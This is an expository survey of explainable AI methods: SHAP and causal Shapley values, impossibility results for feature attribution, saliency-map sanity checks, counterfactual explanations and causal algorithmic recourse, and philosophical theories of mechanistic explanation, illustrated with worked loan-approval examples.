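In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members according to what each adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to features in a method called SHAP. Suppose we learn an applicant's features one at a time and update the output we expect from the model after each. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it changes the expected output, over all the orders in which we could learn the features. For feature i out of n features,

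φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the values of those features. The first bracket is the share of orderings of all the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when we also learn the value of feature i.

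Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which in SHAP is the average output. A missing feature must score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its score must not fall. These conditions determine the scores only once we have defined v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. The model needs a value for every feature, so to define v(S) we have to choose how to fill in the unknown ones.

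One way to fill in the unknown features is to condition on the known ones, drawing the unknown values from applicants who share the known values. The other is to set the known features by intervention and draw the unknown values from the whole population.

The choice can change which features get credit. In a simplified version of the bank's town, income and postcode are each coded as 1 (high income, north) or 0 (low income, south). Each value is equally common, and the two features have the same value for 90% of applicants. The model outputs the income value. For an applicant with a high income and a northern postcode, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the two features' scores must add up to the difference, 0.5.

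If we know only her income, the expected output is 1 on either method. If we know only her postcode, conditioning gives 0.9, because 90% of northerners have high incomes. Intervening gives 0.5, because typing "north" on everyone's form leaves half of them with low incomes. There are two orders in which we can learn the features:

- With conditioning, income adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3. Postcode adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.2.
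- With intervention, income adds 0.5 in both orders and postcode adds nothing in either, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages of the model's output. Since these are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which has the same effect as intervening. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this approximation was the correct definition of SHAP. They distinguished real-world features, such as an applicant's income, from the model's inputs, such as the number in the income field. The inputs cause the output, regardless of how the real-world features affect one another. To measure one input's contribution, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they usually do. They warned that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating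 the conditional averages more accurately were making it worse.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, where intervention gave much smaller errors than conditioning. This evidence is weaker than their argument because the formula they used for the correct score is identical to the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so conditioning was bound to give larger errors.

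### Changes in the world

Intervening on a model's inputs ignores the effects that features have on one another outside the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) includes these effects by applying Pearl's do-operator to the real-world features instead of the model's inputs. When the method sets one feature, it gives the others the values they would take if someone had changed that feature in the world.

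The scores then depend on how the two features are causally related. If postcode affects income, moving people north gives 90% of them high incomes, so the expected output is 0.9 and postcode scores 0.2. If income affects postcode, or a confounder such as family wealth explains their correlation, moving people north leaves their incomes unchanged, so postcode scores 0.

| How we fill in the unknown features | Income | Postcode | Question the scores fit |
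|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the known features | 0.3 | 0.2 | How does learning each feature change what an observer expects the model to output? |
| Set the model's inputs | 0.5 | 0 | Which entries on the form does the model respond to? |
| Change the world, where postcode affects income | 0.3 | 0.2 | How would changing each feature in people's lives affect the output? |
| Change the world, where income affects postcode | 0.5 | 0 | The same |

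Causal Shapley values can also separate direct from indirect effects. When postcode affects income, postcode's entire attribution of 0.2 is indirect, because the model never uses postcode itself. Reporting the two parts separately prevents readers from concluding that the model uses postcode.

When one feature causes another, there is also a case for counting only the orders in which the cause comes first. Postcode would then score 0.4 and income 0.1. Heskes and colleagues note that people often give most of the credit to the root cause, but they found these asymmetric scores less stable. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength between two features can move all the credit from one to the other.

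Heskes and colleagues illustrated the difference with a model that predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted about 6,100 rentals for the first day and 6,200 for the second. Scores based on the model's inputs explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, which reflects that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The researchers find this more natural, but they left it to future user studies to test whether other people agree.

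The method requires at least a partial causal order, such as "season comes before weather". For correlated features with no order between them, the user must also say whether the features affect each other or share a hidden cause. The user cannot always learn this from the data, as in the example of the two towns with identical records.

### Inputs that never occur

Setting inputs independently produces unrealistic applicants. In the worked example, only 5% of applicants have both a northern postcode and a low income, but that combination appears on half of the forms we use to find the effect of typing "north". With more features, we might give the model a form for a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The training data doesn't constrain the model's output for such a form.

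Suppose every applicant with a high income had a northern postcode, and no one else did. Training could then produce any of four rules: approve high incomes, approve northern postcodes, approve applicants with either, or approve applicants with both. All four rules treat every real applicant identically. Yet for a high-income northern applicant, intervening on the inputs gives income and postcode scores of 0.5 and 0 for the income rule, 0 and 0.5 for the postcode rule, and 0.25 each for the other two. Conditioning gives 0.25 each for all four rules because it uses only combinations that occur. These equal scores are a good argument for conditioning if we care only about how the model treats people like those in the data.

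But the four rules are different programs. If high earners start moving south, the postcode rule will refuse them and the income rule won't. An auditor who wants to know which rule the bank has must try unrealistic forms, because the rules give the same decisions on realistic ones. The model's response to unrealistic forms is part of its behaviour, even though it may be an accident of training.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither method is better in general. Intervening is "true to the model" and conditioning is "true to the data". They tested the first claim on a model that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and replaced the top ones with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This shows that the ranking finds the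 inputs that matter to the model's predictions. It doesn't show that applicants could lower their risk this way, because the test changed each feature without any of the effects a real change would have on the others.

For the second half, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. It sometimes picks the wrong gene, and scores faithful to the model repeat that mistake. Conditioning spreads the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want this wider list.

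A defender of intervention can reply that the biologist should change the model instead of the explanation. Chen and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they used a type of linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, interventional scores spread the credit among those genes too. Conditional scores can also mislead people who read them as descriptions of the model. In a model of mortality that did not use body mass index, conditioning gave the index credit and reduced the scores of the features the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, but they concede that an ordinary check for correlations would also work. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between intervention and conditioning a source of controversy.

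### What the scores cannot tell a user

Even when a score correctly measures a feature's causal contribution, a user may not be able to answer her question from it. A borrower, for example, may want to know whether earning slightly more would help her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users cannot reliably answer such questions from a large class of scores. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

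A model with only one feature shows why completeness causes problems. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, its average output is 0.5, and it gives an applicant 0.7. Completeness requires income to score 0.2, the difference between her output and the average, whether a small raise would increase her output, reduce it or not change it. Another applicant, whose output happens to be 0.5, gets a score of zero for income even though nothing else affects her result.

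The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant's input and any score, there is a model with both, because we can adjust the model's behaviour far from that input until the feature gets the required score. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough for this adjustment, and neural networks usually are. If a user has only a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature helps" and "raising it hurts", the accuracies she can guarantee under each hypothesis add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

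This is a worst-case result and might not hold for the models that training produces in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied one feature at a time to determine whether raising it would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Judged against these answers, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the questions concerned small changes, but every method was close to guessing on images.

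Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. Suppose we want to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, a test with about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this method works only for narrow questions.

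### Checks on image explanations

Heat maps can also look convincing when they have little to do with the model. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

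*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity check results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. An ordinary photograph of a bird may be a poor test, since any map that outlines the bird will look right. Even a map that passes, and so depends on the model's parameters, can mislead people about what the model relies on.

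Developers often hope that a map will reveal a misleading cue they had not thought of, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained X-ray and dog-breed classifiers on images in which one class carried a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that the classifiers relied on these cues by adding them to other images and watching the predictions change. Maps highlighted a visible cue when a researcher knew about it and examined an image that contained it, but they gave no clear sign of a problem on images without the cue. Some maps also highlighted the cue for models that did not rely on it.

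Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. None of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants who had not been told about possible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. Even if they can, a developer still has to recognise the sign of a cue, which participants in the user study failed to do.

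### Attributing outcomes in the world

A doctor may care less about what made a model predict cancer than about what causes cancer. Changing a model's inputs can answer her question only in special circumstances. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling ice cream doesn't drown anyone. They proved that the features whose entries affect the prediction are exactly the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

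- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The independences in the data match those that the causal structure implies.
- The model has learned the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features.

The ice-cream model violates the first condition because weather is not among its features. If the conditions held and temperature were included, its predictions would not depend on ice cream. Cheng and colleagues show that when some causes are unmeasured, features can affect the prediction because they are causes or effects of the missing variables, and sometimes only because of a misleading correlation.

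In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to build knowledge of the world into the scores. They infer a causal graph from the data with a standard algorithm that tests which variables remain correlated after allowing for others. They fill in unknown features according to this graph, as Heskes and colleagues do. Then they multiply each feature's score by its estimated share of the total causal effect on the real outcome, and rescale the scores to add up to the required total.

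In one simulation, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also led people to drink coffee. Ordinary SHAP gave coffee a score of about 1.95 and Causal SHAP gave it 0. But Causal SHAP gives 0 to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model uses it. Suppose that the bank's model used only postcode, and that in the town income affected both postcode and repayment but postcode did not affect repayment. Causal SHAP would then give income the full 0.5 and postcode 0, even though the model uses only postcode. An applicant who relied on this explanation would not learn that the bank's decision was based on her postcode.

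Causal SHAP also assumes that no hidden variable affects the data and, when it fills in features, that relationships are linear with normally distributed noise. On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues revealed features to a model in order of their scores and measured how well it could distinguish patients with a disease from those without. On the main measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP beat the best alternative by less than 0.001 on each dataset. Results on this measure varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the difference does not show that Causal SHAP is better.

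The Causal Attribution Score of Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, explains real outcomes instead of the model's output, which avoids confusing the model with the world. The user declares a set of possible actions, such as a training course and a cash bonus for unemployed people, and v(S) becomes the expected real outcome if a person receives the actions in S. Shapley's formula then divides the joint effect among the actions, and each action's score is its share of the total, ignoring signs. In simulations with three actions that affected one another's results, the average error in these shares was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that estimated each action's effect separately. As expected, the advantage disappeared when the actions did not interact.

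These scores require the same assumptions as any study of treatment effects. The actions must be well defined, and some people of every relevant kind must have received each combination. The user must specify whether one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. No unmeasured variable can confound the actions and the outcome.

Georgiades and Varnava also use a related score to rank personal characteristics by how much they account for differences in a treatment's estimated effect. They applied it to an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependant ranked thirteenth among the features a model used to predict how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that accounted for differences in the effect of the bonus. The second ranking might help an official decide whom to offer a bonus, but it doesn't imply that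 changing someone's number of dependants would change how she responds to the bonus.

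## Counterfactual explanations

A refused loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have got her the loan, which she can't learn from a feature's score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is refused a loan that she would have received with an income of £45,000. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one in future, without anyone having to describe how the model works internally.

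### Finding the nearest change

Let f be the model, x the applicant's actual input and y′ the output she wants. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an altered input x′ if its output is far from the target y′. The second, d, measures how far x′ is from the original input. In practice, the search finds the best x′ for a given weight λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

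The distance has to compare changes in pounds with changes in years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature varies among people, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median of people's distances from the feature's median. Suppose five people earn £30,000, £40,000, £50,000, £60,000 and £90,000. The median is £50,000, and the distances from it are £20,000, £10,000, £0, £10,000 and £40,000, so the MAD is £10,000. A raise of £5,000 counts as a change of 0.5. The MAD would be the same if the richest person earned £900,000, so one extreme case does not distort the scale.

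This distance also favours sparse solutions, which change few features. Suppose one scaled unit of income adds 3 points to a credit score, one unit of savings adds 2, and an applicant needs 6 more points. The nearest solution is two more units of income and no change in savings. If we squared the changes before adding them, the nearest solution would be about 1.4 units of income and 0.9 of savings, because one large change then adds more to the distance than two moderate ones.

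Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, they searched for changes that would have led to an average prediction. When they measured distance by squared changes without scaling, the search returned meaningless values, such as −0.3 for race, which was coded as 0 or 1. With the distance above and race restricted to its two values, the explanations were short. One Black student would have received an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. This is evidence that the network treated that student differently because of race. The explanations for white students left race unchanged, even though the network was the same, so Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged feature may still have affected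 the decision.

Later researchers added further constraints:

- **Plausibility:** the altered input should resemble a real case. For an image classifier, the nearest change is often a scattering of tiny alterations to pixels that nobody can see.
- **Actionability:** the person should be able to make the change, which rules out getting younger. A higher credit score is plausible, because similar people have one, but it is not actionable, because nobody can set her own score directly.
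- **Diversity:** the list should offer several different changes, so that someone who cannot earn more might save more instead. Wachter and colleagues suggested starting the search from several random points and keeping the different solutions.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In Wachter and colleagues' definition, every feature that the explanation does not mention keeps its actual value, whereas in Pearl's third kind of question, changing one feature may change others. To avoid confusing the two, *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) calls Wachter's kind "contrastive" and keeps "counterfactual" for Pearl's.

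The two meanings are the same if the question is only about the model, because one field on a form does not affect another and a fixed program has no hidden background factors to infer. They differ if the question is about the applicant's life, because a higher income might also have left her with more savings.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they thought accurate ones were too hard to build and to explain to the public, and unnecessary for some purposes. For example, an applicant may want to check whether a mistake in her records led to the refusal. Correcting a typing error in the income field doesn't change her savings, so it is right to hold the other fields fixed.

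### Causes that the list leaves out

Baron tests these explanations against Woodward's definition of a direct cause, applied to the model rather than the world. He argues that a list of counterfactuals always identifies at least one cause of the output but may omit others.

Baron's borrower Sara has an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000, and would have been approved with 4,000 more of either. Each counterfactual changes only one feature, so income and savings both meet the definition of a cause. Baron then supposes that she would have needed 4,000 more income and also to be married. Neither change is enough alone, so he treats income and marital status as a single variable whose values are pairs. Changing the pair changes the output, so the pair is a cause and each member is part of a cause. Any set of features can be combined this way, so every counterfactual on a list identifies some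 cause.

To show that the list can omit causes, Baron imagines a model with only three possible inputs. One is the actual input. Another differs from it only in feature A, and the third differs from it only in feature B, but by a larger amount. Either change would flip the output, so A and B are both causes, but a search for the nearest change returns only A.

A bank could exploit its choice of distance measure to hide discrimination. Baron imagines Alex, a refused borrower who suspects that the model used his race. The bank has designed its measure so that a change of race always counts as further away than a change to income, savings or debt. If one of those other changes would flip the output, the explanation Alex receives will never mention race, even if changing race would flip it too. An honest bank would also omit race if it required the changes to be actionable, since nobody can change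 their race.

Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. We compile the first by giving every feature and every group of features all its possible values, while holding the rest at their actual values, and recording whatever changes the output. Alex could search this list to decide whether to contest the refusal. The second list contains the usual nearby, actionable counterfactuals, which would help Sara decide what to do next. Baron admits that nobody has shown the first list is feasible to compute. A model with 20 features has 1,048,575 groups to test, and most groups have many combinations of values. Alex can answer part of his question with much less computation by having someone edit only the race field and rerun the model.

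### Idle changes

The guarantee of at least one genuine cause is too easily met as Baron states it. In the bank example, the model approves anyone earning at least £50,000 and ignores postcode. Suppose a southerner on £40,000 is told that they would have been approved with £50,000 and a northern postcode. If we treat income and postcode as one variable, changing it changes the output, so postcode counts as part of a cause even though it has no effect. A method that altered every field at random until the output changed would also meet the guarantee. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, notes that changing all the variables will always produce some counterfactual explanation, but one of little use.

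The problem is worse for Baron's complete list. If income changes the output on its own, so does income together with race. Race would then appear on the list as part of a cause even if the bank ignores it, and Alex would learn nothing from seeing it there. Baron's sample list separates a feature that is a cause on its own from groups that work jointly, which suggests that he means to include only groups in which every feature is needed. But neither his definition nor his procedure excludes groups with unnecessary features.

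The list therefore must also meet the condition that undoing any one of the changes would restore the original output. An exactly nearest counterfactual always meets this condition. If one of its changes were unnecessary, undoing it would keep the new output and give an input nearer to the actual one, so the counterfactual would not have been the nearest. Baron's guarantee is therefore informative when the search is exact, because every feature on the list made a difference.

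In practice, searches are often approximate. Wachter and colleagues' procedure can get stuck at a local optimum, which may contain idle changes. A plausibility constraint can also introduce idle changes, even when the search is exact. If a method requires the altered applicant to be typical of high earners, it may move her to the north as well as raise her income, because most high earners live there. Developers can remove idle changes by undoing changes one at a time and rerunning the model until every remaining change is needed.

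Even then, the explanation shows only that the features made a difference at the values tried. As Buijsman argued, a reader needs a generalisation to know what would happen at other values.

### From explanation to advice

A change that would flip the output on paper may be poor advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input, and counting the action's effects on other features. In their example, a lender approves an applicant if

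salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ 225,000

An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 scores 200,000, which is 25,000 short of the required 225,000. If her balance stayed the same, her salary would have to reach 100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so each extra unit of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the score. A raise of 10,000 is therefore enough, because it brings her salary to 85,000 and her balance to 28,000, for a score of 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

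The calculation follows Pearl's three steps. Her salary accounts for 22,500 of her balance, so we infer that the other 2,500 comes from another source. We set her salary to 85,000, then recompute her balance as 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500. The method repeats this for many possible actions and, among those that lead to approval, picks the one that takes the least effort.

The contrast between 100,000 and 85,000 is a little unfair to the older approach, because the nearest counterfactual in Karimi and colleagues' own calculation raises the balance by 5,000 and leaves the salary unchanged. This advice would work, since the balance affects nothing else in the example. They count it as about twice as hard as the raise to 85,000 because they divide each change by the feature's range among applicants. But an applicant might find it easier to borrow 5,000 from her family than to find a better-paid job.

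They also compared the approaches on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people, the older approach required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures are based on the assumptions that their causal graph of the features is right and that linear equations describe it.

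Ignoring causal links can also lead to advice that recommends too small a change. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 needs a raise of 0.5 if her spending stays the same. If she spends half of any raise, she needs a raise of 1. If she spends all of it, no raise will help.

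Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, changing the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if those features don't affect others. Otherwise, the person acting on it must also prevent the side effects, which may be difficult or impossible.

### Saying what to leave alone

Correct advice can mislead someone who doesn't know its assumptions. The applicant who hears that a salary of 85,000 will get her the loan may conclude that her savings don't matter and spend them. Beckers therefore argues that an explanation meant to guide action must also identify which variables to leave unchanged.

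Leaving a variable alone differs from holding it fixed. The applicant could hold her balance fixed at 25,000 only by spending what she would otherwise save from her raise, and she would then need a salary of 100,000. If she leaves the balance alone, it rises with her salary, and a salary of 85,000 is enough. In Beckers's version the score must exceed 225,000, so she needs slightly more. A useful explanation would be: "You would be approved with a salary of 85,000, provided you go on saving as you do now."

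Beckers applies the same idea to explanations that state what is sufficient for an outcome. In his version of the example, everyone with savings above a million rents a safety deposit box at the bank, so everyone who has a box gets a loan. A model trained on these records might learn that a box guarantees approval. Advising applicants to rent one would be absurd, because renting a box doesn't make anyone richer. Savings of 45,001 do guarantee approval, whatever the applicant's salary.

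Standard counterfactual explanations cannot answer some questions about action. Beckers imagines an approved applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. Changing her income alone would not have led to a refusal, because she would still have had enough savings. But her income matters if she is thinking of changing jobs, because at 250,000 she could spend all her savings and still be approved, while at 200,000 she could not. Beckers therefore counts the higher income as an actual cause of the approval. In his theory, every counterfactual explanation changes at least one feature that is an actual cause, but an actual cause may not appear in any counterfactual explanation. His proof assumes that we have a complete, deterministic causal model.

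### Whether the advice stays valid

An applicant may need months or years to follow advice, and much can change before she reapplies. Plečko and colleagues therefore distinguish a second attempt from a counterfactual version of the first. Suppose a student fails an exam without having attended the teaching assistants' office hours. When we ask whether she would have passed if she had attended, we hold her sleep and stress as they were on the day. Both may be different when she resits the exam, although her ability will probably be much the same. Earlier work on causal recourse did not separate the question about the first exam from the question of whether she will pass the resit if she attends. Plečko and colleagues estimate the chance of success at the second attempt from ordinary records, using assumptions about how these background factors vary and how closely a person's two attempts resemble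 each other. Researchers can test the assumption about resemblance if they have records of people's repeated attempts.

The lender may also change its model, or stronger applicants may compete for a limited number of places. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) deals with this by training a system to give recommendations that remain valid for a chosen period.

Advice based on a counterfactual explanation can stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to screen applicants for software jobs. The model favors applicants with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because good programmers often have these. A degree improves an applicant's skills, but GitHub activity is mostly an effect of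 skill, and free tools can fake it. If the company advises rejected applicants to increase their activity, many will do so without becoming better programmers. When the company retrains the model on the new data, the model will give activity less weight and may reject the people who followed the advice.

König and colleagues simulated this in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. They compared nearest counterfactuals, causal recourse, and a method that recommends only actions likely to improve the person's real qualification. In the college setting, retraining reduced acceptance among people who had followed the advice by nearly 80% for both nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse. For the improvement method, retraining did not change acceptance in any setting. König and colleagues designed the settings so that changing an effect of qualification was easier than changing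 a cause, so the size of the drop is not an estimate of what happens in practice. But the experiment shows that causal recourse can fail even when its causal model is correct, because it is designed to change the model's output and not the outcome the model predicts.

Recommending changes only to real causes of qualification is usually safer, but it can also fail. In one of König and colleagues' examples, 55% of applicants who already have a degree are qualified. The model rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and 18% of them would be qualified after getting a degree. Their applications would then look the same as those of earlier graduates. If a fifth of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice, about 43% of graduates in the data are qualified, and a model trained on it that requires at least a 50% chance of being qualified will reject all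 graduates.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives conditions under which developers can efficiently compute a model that remains suitable after people respond to its advice. Like König and colleagues' analysis, it assumes that the causal model is known.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

The main objection to causal recourse is that it relies on this assumption. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that methods without an explicit causal model make causal assumptions too. Anyone who turns a nearest counterfactual into advice assumes either that the features do not affect one another or that people can block the effects without any effort. This is a good defence of causal thinking about advice, but it doesn't make any particular causal graph more likely to be right.

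Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. For cases where we know only the graph, meaning which features affect which, they offer two ways to find actions that will probably work. The first considers many possible sets of equations and weights them by how well they fit the data, assuming that background factors add normally distributed noise. The second makes no assumption about the equations and estimates an action's average effect on people similar to the applicant, though the applicant may differ from that average. Chou and colleagues report that, in tests on artificial data, these methods gave more reliable advice than methods that ignored the uncertainty.

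Often the causal graph is unknown as well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant with savings and debts. The data fit two graphs equally well, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. If the applicant sets both her savings and her debt to suitable values, she will be approved under either graph, because it no longer matters which affects the other. This takes slightly more effort than the easiest action under either graph.

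Li and colleagues' method looks for the easiest action that works under every causal graph compatible with the data. Sometimes no such action exists, so they also allow actions that work under only a chosen share of the graphs. In a simulation with 20 features, relaxing the requirement raised the number of people who received a recommendation from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number for whom it worked fell from 251 (74% of recipients) to 184 (42%). About a quarter of the recommendations failed even under the strict requirement, probably because the equations fitted to each graph were only estimates.

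## Mechanistic explanation

Feature scores and counterfactual explanations relate a model's inputs to its outputs. They can show that a higher income would have changed a lender's decision, but not how the model used income to reach that decision. A mechanistic explanation identifies the model's working parts, what each does, and how they combine to turn an input into an output.

### What a mechanism is

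The modern idea of a mechanism comes mostly from philosophers of biology. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses the greenhouse effect as an example. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and gases in the atmosphere absorb it and trap the heat. The sun, the Earth and the gases are entities, and radiating and absorbing are activities. Organisation matters because the gases trap heat only if they surround the Earth.

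Later philosophers dropped the word "regular" so that a one-off process can count as a mechanism. They still hold that every mechanism is a mechanism for something, and that what belongs to it depends on the behaviour we want to explain. A car's pistons belong to the mechanism that moves it, but its windscreen wipers don't.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanation, which explains an event by its earlier causes, from constitutive explanation, which explains it by the parts that make it up. The mimosa plant, for example, folds its leaves when touched. "Somebody touched it" is an etiological explanation of why the leaves folded. A constitutive explanation describes the events that make up the folding: certain cells release potassium, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses.

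We can ask why a model produced a particular output or how it is able to perform a task. "The photograph contained a wheel" may explain why an image classifier output "car" on one occasion. To explain how the classifier can recognise cars, we have to describe its parts. Anyone can open a mechanical clock and watch it work, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the mechanisms of brains and neural networks are much harder to see. Researchers therefore alter one part at a time to learn what it contributes.

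### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Many parts of a mimosa have nothing to do with folding, so we need a test of relevance. Craver proposed one in 2007, known as mutual manipulability. A part's activity is relevant to the behaviour of the whole if we can change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and change the part's activity by intervening on the behaviour. For example, a chemical that stops potassium from moving should interfere with the folding, and touching the plant to make it fold should change how the potassium moves.

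A part belongs to the mechanism that classifies pictures only if changing the part affects the classification and changing the picture affects the part. A computer's fan doesn't meet the second condition. If the fan breaks, the computer overheats and stops classifying pictures, but giving the computer a different picture has no effect on the fan. An artificial neuron might become active whenever a picture contains a curve but have no effect on the label, in which case it doesn't meet the first condition.

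Craver relied on Woodward's definition of an intervention, which requires that an intervention on X can affect Y only through X. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that interventions on a whole can't meet this requirement. The leaves can't fold differently unless something in their cells is different. Any touch that changes the folding therefore also changes the cells, but not through the folding, since the folding is what the cells are doing. If no such intervention is possible, no part can pass Craver's test, so no part counts as relevant to what its whole does. Saying that the folding causes the changes in the cells would avoid this result, but most defenders of mechanistic explanation deny that wholes cause changes in their own parts, because a cause should be separate from its effect and come before it.

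An intervention that directly changes several variables at once is "fat-handed". Baumgartner and Gebharter use fat-handedness as additional evidence that a part is relevant. If every way we find of changing the whole also changes some of the proposed parts, the best explanation is that the whole's behaviour consists in what those parts do. On their view, we have to infer a part's relevance because no single experiment can show it directly. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* also appeals to fat-handed interventions, and argues that the conflict between Craver's test and Woodward's theory is only apparent.

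In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) instead changed the test, so that a relevant part is one that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. We can check this with two matched experiments. In one, we trigger the input and observe the part. In the other, we alter the part and observe the output. Touching the mimosa is then an ordinary intervention on an input, and nobody has to intervene on the folding itself.

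Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver's original theory aimed both to separate relevant parts from irrelevant ones and to describe how parts explain wholes without causing them. The new test seems better suited to the first aim, since a part that lies between two events in a causal chain is just another cause. The first aim is enough for researchers who study neural networks. They can give a network a picture and record what a component does, then change the component and record the output, without deciding how wholes relate to their parts.

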